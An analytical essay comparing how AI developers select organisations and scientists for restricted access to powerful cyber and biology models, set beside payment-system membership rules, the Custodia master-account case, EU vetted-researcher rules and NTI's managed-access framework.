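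Reviewers sometimes have good reason to override the published conditions. An applicant who meets all of them may turn out to have a new owner with ties to a criminal group, and nearly everyone would want the reviewer to refuse. Anthropic leaves room for such cases by warning that matching a row of its evidence table doesn't guarantee approval. Admitting an organisation that fails the conditions is harder to justify, since they presumably exist to keep out applicants whose access would be dangerous or less useful.

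The two kinds of discretion can look identical from the outside. If Anthropic turned the hospital company down, an observer couldn't tell whether its reviewers had judged an attack survivable, doubted the company's security, or preferred another customer. Written reasons that somebody could check would show which explanation was right. They would also make overriding more awkward, because the gatekeeper would have to admit to it in writing.

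### The case for discretion

The case for letting a developer choose by judgement rests on several premises, and some are much better than others.

Defenders of discretion often start by arguing that an attacker who knows the test will prepare for it. This is a fair worry about a rule such as a minimum company age, since an attacker can buy an old shell company. It is a weak argument for discretion in Glasswing's case, because Anthropic was looking for organisations whose code huge numbers of people depend on, and an attacker can't easily acquire 100 million users. An attacker can, however, gain a trusted role in widely used software. In 2024 a software engineer discovered that somebody had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression tool in many Linux systems, and had then planted a back door in it. That person would have met a published test for maintainers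 of critical software, and probably an unpublished one too, having already fooled people who worked with them. Monitoring partners after admission is better protection against such an attacker than keeping the test secret.

Vague criteria also encourage gaming. Applicants who don't know the test put their effort into contacts and persuasion, as the organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic did.

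A stronger premise is that new risks arrive faster than anyone can write rules for them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes a comparison from Anthropic's tests. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An admission rule written in February and based on Opus 4.6's abilities could easily have been far too loose by April.

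This is a good reason to start with a broad standard, which is easier to apply to unexpected cases than detailed rules are, but it doesn't justify keeping the standard private. A developer can publish a standard as easily as it can publish rules. On 7 April, for example, Anthropic could have announced in three lines that it would favour organisations whose software many people depended on and that could fix flaws quickly and keep the model secure. Those criteria wouldn't have needed changing for the next model.

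Discretion also let Anthropic recruit its first 50 organisations much faster, because it could call people it knew instead of designing a form, advertising it and reading thousands of replies. A long selection process would have left serious flaws open in the meantime. Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without adequate safeguards, so every week before then was useful. Willison, an independent software developer who was not a partner, thought giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

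I find no good answer to this argument for the first group, but it is weaker for the second. In the eight weeks between the launch and the June expansion, Anthropic consulted several outside groups and published a long progress report, so it had time to describe what it was looking for. The need for speed also explains only why a developer might not write criteria before choosing partners. It could still write down its reasons afterwards without delaying anyone's access.

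Finally, some reasons have to stay secret. A government might warn a developer that a foreign intelligence service has a source inside an applicant, and the developer couldn't repeat this to the applicant. A partner might not want attackers to know that it has many unfixed flaws. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Glasswing partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements covering their findings. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that partners could warn others. Around the same time, Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, objected that no contract should stop anyone from sharing urgent cyber risks.

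That dispute over findings is a useful precedent for admissions. The partners had genuine reasons for confidentiality, but Anthropic still found that it could release much more than it had at first. Developers could probably release more about admissions too. A developer can keep the intelligence tip secret and still publish the criterion "we refuse applicants who pose a risk of diversion". It can give most rejected applicants a reason in private. It can also publish how many organisations of each type asked for access and how many got it, which would identify nobody if the groups were large enough.

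### How payment systems admit members

Gatekeepers in other fields have had to balance safety against open access for much longer than AI developers have, and three of them are useful comparisons.

| Gatekeeper | Who writes the criteria | Who decides | Does meeting the criteria guarantee entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | No published guarantee |
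| Payment and settlement systems | The operator, under international standards | The operator | Depends on the operator's rules |
| Federal Reserve master accounts | Congress sets legal eligibility; the Federal Reserve Board publishes guidelines | A regional Reserve Bank | No |
| Platform data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | EU lawmakers | A national regulator | Yes |

Financial market infrastructures are the systems banks and traders use to pay one another and complete trades. Admitting the wrong member is dangerous because a member that can't pay may pass its losses on to the others. In 2012 two international bodies, CPMI for payments and IOSCO for securities regulation, issued standards for these systems. CLS's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* explains that the standards apply to every infrastructure important enough to threaten the wider financial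 system. Under Principle 18, which covers admission, an infrastructure should have "objective, risk-based, and publicly disclosed criteria" that permit fair and open access, as quoted by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

So an industry with a lot to lose from bad members has accepted public criteria as its norm, though it doesn't rely on them alone. New Zealand has turned Principle 18 into a binding rule. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *FMI Standard 18* (2023) requires operators to keep restrictions to a minimum, monitor members continuously and have procedures for suspending those that stop complying. A bank that hides its weakness when it applies may therefore still be caught later. Continuous monitoring is a reasonable answer to the worry about gaming, and AI developers are well placed to adopt it because they can often see what a model's users are doing.

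Outsiders also check whether countries apply the standards properly. BIS's *PFMI implementation database* publishes ratings with explanations. For example, it rates Australia's rules for trade repositories, which keep records of financial trades, as "broadly consistent" with the principle on legal foundations and lists what is missing. But the ratings only cover a country's rules, so an operator could still treat an applicant unfairly under rules with a perfect rating.

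The comparison is limited because clearing houses and AI developers face different kinds of harm. A clearing house's main concern is that an honest member will run out of money, a risk it can measure from accounts and cover with collateral. An AI developer's concern is that a member will misuse the model or let somebody steal access to it, and no deposit can retrieve an exploit that has reached a criminal group. Trustworthiness is also harder to express in numbers than capital requirements are, so an AI developer that adopted the wording of Principle 18 would probably still have vaguer criteria than a clearing house.

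### Custodia Bank and the Federal Reserve

A master account is a bank's account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Banks need one for direct access to the Fed's payment services, and one of twelve regional Reserve Banks decides whether to open it. In August 2022, the Federal Reserve Board's *Guidelines for Evaluating Account and Services Requests* set out how the Reserve Banks should assess requests. Compliance Chief 360's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Final Guidance For Evaluating Access Requests* quotes Lael Brainard, then the Board's vice chair, promising "a consistent and transparent process".

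The guidelines consist of six principles and three tiers of review, according to JD Supra's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Guidelines for Master Account Access*. The first principle concerns legal eligibility. The others concern whether an institution would create undue risk for the Reserve Bank, the payment system, financial stability or the wider economy, or would interfere with monetary policy. These are standards rather than rules, because deciding what is "undue" takes judgement. The tiers determine how closely the Reserve Bank reviews an applicant, but not whether it grants access. Patomak's *Federal Reserve Board Announces Updated Guidelines for Account Access, But Questions Remain* concluded at the time that Reserve Banks kept considerable discretion.

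Custodia Bank, which has a Wyoming charter and serves companies that deal in digital assets, applied to the Kansas City Reserve Bank in October 2020. In January 2021 the Reserve Bank confirmed that Custodia was legally eligible and mentioned "no showstoppers". The guidelines came out 19 months later, while the application was still pending. The Reserve Bank then put Custodia in the strictest tier and refused its application in January 2023, as Bitcoin Magazine's *Tenth Circuit Hands Fed a Win* recounts. The Reserve Bank had judged Custodia partly by criteria that didn't exist when Custodia applied.

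Custodia sued, arguing that an eligible bank has a right to an account, and lost. In October 2025 a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled that the statutes let Reserve Banks refuse eligible institutions, and that the Board in Washington had not unduly interfered, as Bloomberg Law's *Wyoming Crypto Bank Custodia Loses Appeal Over Fed Account* (2025) reported. The full court voted seven to three in March 2026 not to rehear the case. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take it up, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The denial leaves the Tenth Circuit's ruling in place but does not endorse it.

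The judges in the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors, et al* (2026) disagreed about what the law was, and their disagreement closely matches the difference between interpreting a criterion and overriding it. In dissent, Judge Timothy Tymkovich read the statute as a rule that eligibility is enough, because it provides that the Fed's services "shall be available" to eligible banks. The majority treated eligibility as necessary but not sufficient, so the Reserve Bank could refuse an eligible bank.

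Both sides also made practical arguments that an AI developer would recognize. The American Bankers Association, a trade group that supported the Fed, warned that removing this discretion would endanger the safety of the Fed's services. Many of its members already had accounts, so they had less to fear from discretion than newcomers did. Tymkovich answered that the Fed had other tools, such as rejecting risky deposits. As far as he knew, Reserve Banks had issued master accounts from 1998 until 2015 without refusing any, and the financial system had coped. He also noted that the stigma of a refusal makes it harder for the rejected bank to reach the payment system through another bank.

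The main lesson for Glasswing is that an organisation can publish its criteria without limiting its discretion, as the Fed did. If Anthropic had published the "could be catastrophic" criterion and its security requirements in April, it could still have refused anyone it chose.

Publishing the criteria still helped Custodia, which knew the grounds on which the Reserve Bank was supposed to judge it and could argue over them in court. In 2022 Congress also ordered the Board to keep a public, searchable database of every request for an account and its outcome. Tymkovich saw this as a way of forcing Reserve Banks to reveal whom they reject. No AI developer has to publish anything similar. A database that named rejected security firms would spread the stigma he described, so publishing only totals would be safer. A restricted tier can also be a better answer to a doubtful applicant than either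 full access or none. In March 2026 the Fed gave the crypto company Kraken a limited "skinny" account, and Banking Dive suggested Custodia might also try for one.

The comparison fails in two ways. A Reserve Bank acts under statutes, so Custodia could at least ask judges what those statutes required. Nobody has a statutory claim to Mythos Preview, so a rejected applicant would have very little basis for a lawsuit. But a refusal probably also did less damage and called for less protection. Tymkovich likened the loss of a master account to "a death sentence" for a bank, while a security team without Mythos Preview could still use weaker public models or a rival's program.

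### Vetted researchers under EU law

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, decides which researchers get access to internal data, for example to study how a recommendation system spreads false health advice. The article covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and explain why they need it for research on certain risks to society. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

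If they demonstrate all this, the regulator has to grant them the status of vetted researchers for that project. The conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, which is rare among the AI programs, though the regulator still has to judge whether a request is necessary and proportionate. The company can ask the regulator to change a request, but not because it dislikes the researcher. Its only grounds are that it doesn't have the data, or that handing the data over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

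This answers the argument that some reasons must stay secret. A platform can take a sensitive objection to the regulator, which can weigh it without publishing the details. An AI developer could do something similar with an outside reviewer. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might be the right place for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term, though it didn't propose that this body choose the members.

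Enforcement has begun, but mostly outside the vetting process. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Public data falls under a separate paragraph of Article 40 that doesn't require vetting by the regulator, so the fine is not evidence of how well the vetting works.

The EU had a particular reason to distrust platforms to choose which researchers get data under Article 40. The researchers may be looking for harm that the platform causes, so it would be tempted to exclude critics. Anthropic's interests in Glasswing were more mixed, since it had much to gain from partners who found and fixed flaws in other companies' software. Leaked platform data can also violate the privacy of millions of people, but unlike leaked access to Anthropic's model, it doesn't give the thief a tool for breaking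 into more systems.

The EU's approach is also slow. Lawmakers adopted the Act in October 2022, and researchers couldn't apply for internal data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months.

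## Legitimacy: how life scientists qualify for access

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe their life science programs as being for organisations, so a scientist's chances of getting access depend heavily on their employer. This is close to the EU's rule that vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation. In cybersecurity, both companies let people who work alone apply for the lowest tier.

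### What a reviewer has to establish

Legitimacy here means the link between a verified person, an accountable institution and a credible research purpose. The reviewer needs to know that the applicant works at the institution now, that the institution has agreed to the project and that it does this kind of research. An applicant who proves his identity with a passport, names a well-known vaccine institute and describes a sensible project on measles might still have left the institute last year, work in its accounts department or have told nobody there about the project.

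Verifying a person's identity lets a developer ban them or report them to the police, but it doesn't establish their training, supervision or reasons for asking. The person's institution can provide some assurance about these, because it hires and trains people, reviews risky experiments and can dismiss staff who break its rules. If users state their purpose, the developer can compare it with their later use. For example, a measles laboratory has an obvious reason to ask about the surface proteins of the measles virus, but much less reason to ask how to keep anthrax spores stable.

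Someone can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a real identity, a respected employer and an excellent reason to study anthrax. Institutions therefore have to keep monitoring their staff after a developer has given them access.

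### OpenAI's routes for life scientists

OpenAI has described several ways for life scientists to get more access than the public. The least open to outsiders is its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Members get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything linked to weapons or other acute risks. Institutions request an application from their account representative. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how good the controls must be, how it selects institutions, or how the program relates to its newer application form for biology.

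That newer form, for Trusted Access for Biology Research, is open to organisations with no existing contract. It covers OpenAI's mainline models rather than its most capable ones for biology. OpenAI sets four requirements:

- a complete and accurate application
- verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation
- a biology research purpose consistent with the institution's mission
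- willingness to provide more information, both before approval and afterwards

Permitted work ranges from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investigating a biotech company before a deal. OpenAI's form also addresses risks from an organisation's own staff, with statements to tick about misconduct policies, ways to report concerns, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. An admitted organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also agrees to cover third-party claims if someone uses its credentials to breach the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

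These requirements cover all the parts of legitimacy, and one of them, that applicants have authority to apply, directly tests the link between person and institution. But OpenAI doesn't list the documents that prove an affiliation. It tells applicants to tick the security statements "that apply" without saying whether leaving one unticked disqualifies them, and it doesn't promise to admit everyone who meets the four requirements.

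OpenAI asks organisations that need its "most bio-capable models" for frontier research to submit a separate request for GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for the life sciences. The biology form distinguishes the two routes only by what the organisation needs and gives no example of a project that mainline models can't handle, so a laboratory may have to guess which request to make.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two more ways to get access to the same model. Under the Rosalind Biodefense program, OpenAI pays for access and gives launch support to developers of defensive tools, such as those that detect outbreaks early or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams, "mission-driven companies" and other qualified research teams can apply from any country. The first group included Fourth Eon Biosecurity,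 which is developing software to catch dangerous DNA orders. The announcement doesn't define "qualified", but its emphasis on clear public benefit gives applicants some idea of what to write.

The other route is for "select U.S. government and allied partners" with approved missions in public health or biodefence. OpenAI said it was already working with, or extending access to, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. OpenAI didn't specify who approves a mission or which countries count as allied, so a health ministry in a country without close ties to the United States couldn't tell whether to apply as a government partner, as a developer, or not at all.

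### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its public Fable models would continue to block professional biology queries, including ones about drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use its Opus models instead. The company was working with the US government on an access program for Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants.

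Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then named the program the Life Sciences Verification Program. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and members of the program get safeguards suited to professional research and development. A laboratory might want this access for work such as protein design. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, a common first step towards a drug. Outside laboratories made the designs. Across the 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%.

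At that point only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to add others in the US and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers could apply for the newest model through the program by late November. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default.

These announcements describe the program's purpose, but none explains what an applicant has to prove. They list no required documents, minimum qualifications or biosafety standards, and they don't make clear whether the earlier restriction to US organisations still holds. Anthropic's sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, offers only to notify people if their organisation "may be eligible". It is also unclear whether a person can apply alone. Anthropic wrote of "vetted individuals and organizations" when it launched Mythos 5.1, but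 its page for Mythos 5.2 mentions vetted organisations and the sign-up form asks about "your organization". Cyber defenders, by contrast, can check their documents against a table Anthropic has published.

### The NTI framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a much more detailed proposal in January. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) matches the checks on a user to the risk of the tool and the kind of access the user would get. The framework draws on case studies, interviews and an expert workshop, so it reflects informed opinion rather than a trial of which checks stop attackers. It is meant for AI tools trained on biological data, such as protein-design models, not general models like Claude.

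The framework has four levels of risk. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1. A broad model trained on proteins or genomes from many forms of life, but not yet tested in the laboratory, is at level 2. Level 3 includes a tool that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades a patient's immunity, provided the tool is unlikely to work for other viruses. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments on what different variants do is at level 4. New experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature and usefulness across many organisms can all raise a tool's level.

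A user with a full copy of a model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. A developer that hosts the model and offers access through an API can monitor how people use it and cut them off. Carter and Butchello therefore ask for less proof from users of a hosted tool.

| Who may use the tool | Main checks, each row adding to the one above | Full copy | Hosted access |
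|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | None | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Identifiable, legitimate users | Working email address or phone number; affiliation with a relevant institution or group | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| The same, with a reason for access | A call or government identification; a link to the scientific community; safety training, if available | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| The same, with a specific project | Evidence such as funding papers, institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the plans | Level 4 | Not required |

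An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can show affiliation. A scientist can show a link to the scientific community through publications, conferences or a profile on ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. If none of these is enough, the reviewer can accept a reasonable explanation here too.

These criteria are based on those of DNA synthesis companies, which screen customers before making genetic material to order. For risky sequences, the companies often require more than NTI would, including a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. They have good reason to be stricter because they ship physical material, while an AI tool supplies only information.

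### The companies' rules beside NTI's

| | NTI framework | OpenAI's biology form | Anthropic's life-science program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email or phone; a call or government identification for riskier tools | Must be verifiable; no method stated | No method stated |
| Institution | An institution or a relevant group | An organisation, through someone with authority to act for it | Sign-up form refers to an organisation |
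| Scientific record | Publications, conferences or an ORCID profile can count | Not among the stated requirements | Not described |
| Purpose | A reason for access to riskier tools | Must fit the institution's mission | Professional research and development |
| Protection against insiders | Not among the checks for hosted tools | Policies, access reviews and a named lead | Not described |

OpenAI and Anthropic both host their models, so even if NTI put those models at level 4, users would need only a confirmed identity, an affiliation, a link to science and a reason for wanting access. OpenAI asks more of the institution, which must submit the application and answer questions about its internal controls. It asks less about the scientist. NTI would let a developer trust a researcher partly on their record, but OpenAI states no role for publications and in effect relies on the employer to vouch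 for the researcher.

A stricter rule might be appropriate for OpenAI's models because a protein-design tool does one job, while a general model can also explain the results, suggest the next experiment and help when it fails. Strictness aside, NTI's framework has the advantage of naming acceptable evidence, which OpenAI's biology form mostly doesn't do. Carter and Butchello want platforms to use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". OpenAI's four requirements provide some transparency, but Anthropic's announcements about its life-science program provide hardly any.

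All of these schemes give more freedom to users who pass more checks. NTI also sorts the tools themselves, so that most harmless ones need no check. OpenAI similarly separates its mainline models from GPT-Rosalind, though it hasn't tied either to a published scale of biological risk like NTI's.

### A virologist at a small institute

Suppose a virologist in Sierra Leone wants help designing a cheap test for local strains of Lassa virus, which causes a dangerous fever. She has a doctorate and ten publications. Her institute has 12 staff, an out-of-date website and no email system of its own, so everyone uses free accounts. Her case for access is strong because she works where the disease occurs and a better test would save lives, but any developer would want to be careful about Lassa.

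She cannot get past the first step of OpenAI's Special Access Program, because the institute has no service agreement and no account representative to ask. The biology form is more promising, because her project fits the institute's mission and the director can authorise the application. The security statements are harder to satisfy. OpenAI gives separation of duties among privileged users as an example of a control, but this means little in an institute where one person looks after all the computers. The director could become the named lead on insider threats, but probably has no training for it. The institute might also hesitate to promise to cover third-party claims, although a public body may be exempt.

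Rosalind Biodefense looks like her best chance because it is open worldwide, OpenAI pays for the access, and she is working on detecting a dangerous disease. She could find out whether "qualified" includes an institute of this size only by applying. With Anthropic, she doesn't know whether her country is eligible.

Under NTI's framework, she would probably get hosted access to a tool at any level. A reviewer could speak to her by video, look up her papers and accept her explanation for using a free email account. Carter and Butchello designed the options with such applicants in mind, after several interviewees asked for flexibility. They warn that measures of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a human to assess the evidence instead of relying on automated checks, which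 would reject a free email address.

"Reasonable explanation" is a very vague criterion, and this flexibility may favor a fluent liar over an honest scientist writing in her third language. Two reviewers could also reach different decisions about the same institute. NTI accepts that these decisions ultimately depend on the reviewer's good faith, which is hard to reconcile with its wish for consistency. Published examples of accepted explanations would help, as published reasons would have with Glasswing. A developer could also ask every applicant without an institutional address for the same substitute, such as a call with the director.

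### A scientist with no institution

One hypothetical applicant is an immunologist who left her university after 20 years and 60 papers on influenza. She works from home on public data, has no laboratory, and wants to study how the virus changes to escape antibodies. Most experts in her field know her work and would gladly vouch for her.

OpenAI's biology form doesn't provide for individual applicants, but she could register a company in an afternoon. The company would be the organisation, its mission would be influenza research, and she would have authority to apply on its behalf. As its only member of staff, she could also be the named lead who watches for insider threats. She might then meet every stated requirement without any added supervision. OpenAI's reviewers can ask for more information and may well notice this. But they would be relying on her record if they admitted her, and a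 refusal would mean applying a condition about an institution's size or independence that isn't on the form.

A malicious applicant could also register a company, so requiring an institution is only as effective as the reviewer's check that someone else is in charge of it.

She would fare better under NTI's framework, which still requires an affiliation but would accept a scientific society or research group that she takes part in. Her publications would establish her link to science, and with a video call or a passport check she would probably qualify for any hosted tool. A full copy of a level 4 tool would be much harder to get, because NTI suggests checking for institutional support or a colleague who knows the plans, though an independent grant might help.

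Anthropic's wider offers to scientists also differ in whether they depend on the person or the institution. In August Anthropic offered laboratories 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, which only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution could claim. Any researcher could apply for its separate credits, worth up to $50,000 a project. These credits did not unlock restricted uses, so the immunologist might have received $50,000 to spend on Claude and still been unable to use its most capable models for her own subject.

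### Is an institution worth requiring?

The best security reason for requiring institutional affiliation is that an institution can notice and act on things outside the conversation with the model, which is all the developer sees. A colleague may wonder why someone is working alone at night, or a biosafety committee may ask why a project needs a particular strain. An institution also has its own reasons to prevent misuse, since its reputation and assets are at risk, and a developer that suspects misuse can contact it.

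However, the scientists who pass this test most easily also tend to have the laboratory and materials an attacker would need. A large institute provides both to its staff, while the immunologist at home would have to find them before she could do any harm with an answer. Requiring an institutional affiliation makes sense only if the institution's supervision reduces the risk more than its equipment increases it. That seems likely for a well-run laboratory with an active biosafety committee, but doubtful for one whose committee is inactive.

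The loss to excluded scientists depends on what they can use instead. Anthropic reports that on one of its protein design tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A researcher loses little if the ordinary version of Opus answers most of her questions, but she may lose nearly all of the model's help if its safeguards block her work, which is most likely with dangerous pathogens like Lassa. Other people are also harmed when a local laboratory is slow to detect an outbreak.

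Requiring an institutional affiliation is therefore reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities, where one wrongly admitted user could cause many deaths and monitoring might detect misuse only after the model has answered. For the large middle range of dual-use work, a verified scientist without an affiliation seems an acceptable risk if they have a public record and use a hosted, monitored account. Checking such people takes more staff time than checking a company registration. Carter and Butchello worry that small academic developers couldn't afford these checks, but OpenAI and Anthropic can.

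Developers could also let another organisation provide the supervision. Carter and Butchello suggest that a funder or research network could run a platform for its own community, whose members and projects it already knows. They report that CEPI has committed to an equitable platform for its own biological AI tools. CEPI could plausibly vouch for a small institute whose work it funds. A university could offer the immunologist a visiting post on condition that its biosafety committee reviews her project, so that she has a supervisor who could reject it.

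## Relevance: do the criteria track risk or commercial standing?

Many admission criteria stand in for something the developer can't observe. OpenAI can't watch a biologist at work, so it asks about her institution. Anthropic can't see how well a company protects its computers, so it asks the company's red team for an audit, an annual report or a bug bounty program. Substitutes like these tend to favour big organisations, which also make better customers. Three questions help to show whether a criterion is relevant to safety:

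- What risk of misuse, or what benefit to defenders, does it track?
- How well does it track it?
- Would a condition that excludes fewer people work as well?

An audit certificate, for example, is a moderately good indicator of the risk that a thief will reach the model through a careless customer. The auditor has examined the company's controls, but perhaps not the team that will use the model. If Anthropic accepted nothing else, it would exclude many companies that can't afford an audit. A bug bounty program is a reasonable substitute, so accepting one excludes fewer companies with little loss of safety.

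### Sorting defenders by importance and competence

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 proposal to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, explains how a developer that cared only about protection might choose among organisations. It rates them on two scales, criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much others depend on an organisation, either because its products underpin the internet or because it keeps an essential service running. Maturity covers the organisation's own security, its record with regulators and past incidents, and its ability to use new AI tools.

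| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, CrowdStrike | First priority |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many energy and water companies | First priority, with extra help or through their security suppliers |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Bug bounty hunters, academic researchers | Second priority, and among the first to lose access if models become much more dangerous |

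The argument for keystone defenders is that a repair upstream protects everyone downstream. When attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, the update reached about 18,000 organisations. A tool that helped SolarWinds catch the intrusion would have done far more good than the same tool used by one of its customers.

The case for admitting large firms is stronger still if the developer has to limit the number of members. Suppose that each member has a 1% chance per year of letting somebody steal its access, and that these risks are independent. With 50 members, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40%. With 500 members, it is over 99%. A developer that stops at 50 will protect the most people by choosing the organisations with the most users, and most of those will be huge companies, even if the developer gives no thought to sales.

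The calculation slightly favours large firms because it counts organisations, while a thief may need only one person's account. Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation in Red Team Access, about as many as 37 two-person testing firms have in total. Large firms probably guard their accounts better, but they also have more that could be stolen.

The proposal's measures are a bigger problem. Its measures of criticality include market share, revenue and enterprise adoption, and its measures of maturity include AI staff, patents and research investment. All of these track wealth, and some probably track it better than they track anything related to security.

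The software project curl shows how far risk and commercial standing can diverge. It is a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at more than 20 billion in blog posts including *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). No company owns curl, so it would score close to zero on revenue, but it would outrank most of the Fortune 500 on the number of people who depend on it. *Asymmetry by Design* also counts dependence in the supply chain, so a developer following its method could still rank curl near the top if it gave that measure much more weight than revenue.

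The proposal acknowledges that restricted access can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and notes that keystone firms already have strong commercial reasons to adopt AI. Giving these firms priority therefore mainly speeds up their adoption, whereas a water company might not get the tool at all without priority.

The proposal's examples of keystone defenders include ten outside government. Ten months later, seven of them were among Project Glasswing's launch partners: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Linux, which the Linux Foundation represented. Cloudflare, Oracle and FireEye were not. Safety reasoning like the proposal's would produce a list full of very large companies, so such a list isn't much evidence of favouritism.

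### Conditions that also affect business

Other conditions concern how a customer buys and uses the model. Each has a plausible security reason and also affects who can make money from access.

| Condition | Security reason | Commercial effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paid plan (both companies) | A payment record makes throwaway accounts harder to create | Brings in some subscriptions |
| Enterprise or API account for higher tiers (Anthropic) | Administrators can limit access to particular staff | Steers teams towards business products |
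| Data retention (required by Anthropic, the default at OpenAI) | The developer can look for misuse | Deters firms that have promised their clients secrecy |
| Separate approval for client work (Anthropic) | The developer can check how the service works and who controls the model | Delays firms that live on client work |
| No products that customers can prompt (Anthropic) | An unvetted customer could steer the model towards an attack | Stops vendors from selling their own security chatbots with these abilities |
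| No resale or downstream access (OpenAI) | A reseller could let in people OpenAI never vetted | Lets OpenAI choose who sells products built on its models |

The paid-plan condition does the least for safety. Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie, which together identify a person much better than a bank card does. A free account held by a verified maintainer would be no more dangerous than a paid one. The condition more likely exists because the models are expensive to run, which is a good reason to charge for them but is unrelated to misuse.

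The limit on higher tiers tracks a real risk and probably excludes few organisations. Anthropic's Team plan can't give different users different permissions, so if a 30-person company on that plan had Red Team Access, its accountant would get a model that writes exploits. With an Enterprise or API account, an administrator can restrict access to a role or workspace. A small firm doesn't need an Enterprise contract, since it can open an API account and set up billing. Anthropic could exclude even fewer organisations by adding individual permissions to Team plans.

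Data retention is closely tied to safety, because Anthropic can't review conversations it hasn't kept. An organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the program for internal work without Anthropic keeping its data. These exemptions are harder to assess, because Anthropic's help page doesn't explain who qualifies. It tells customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, to ask their account team about an exemption. Unlike a large bank, a bug bounty hunter on a basic plan probably has no account team to ask.

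Anthropic may have good grounds for these exemptions. A bank might monitor its own staff so closely that Anthropic's monitoring would add little. But in that case the relevant criterion is good internal monitoring, and a small firm that could demonstrate it should qualify too. Anthropic is also preparing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will let "eligible organizations" store the data in cloud systems they control. How much this helps small firms will depend on how Anthropic defines "eligible".

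Testing firms are at a clear disadvantage because they need separate approval for client work, and each service needs its own. A big bank's red team can start testing after one approval, while a firm that does the same tests for ten small banks needs two, one after the other. For a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate Claude and customers receive only finished work, Anthropic asks how the service runs, who the security contact is and which company officer signs off. These questions are sensible for a business that works on other people's systems, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. It could remove most of the disadvantage by reviewing a firm's two applications together.

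Anthropic has a stronger justification for refusing, so far, to approve products that customers can prompt. In August it said that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Somebody who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic's own Claude Security has a similar limit. It scans an Enterprise customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but doesn't let the customer prompt Mythos. If Anthropic wanted only to handicap its competitors, it would probably have set a looser limit for its own product.

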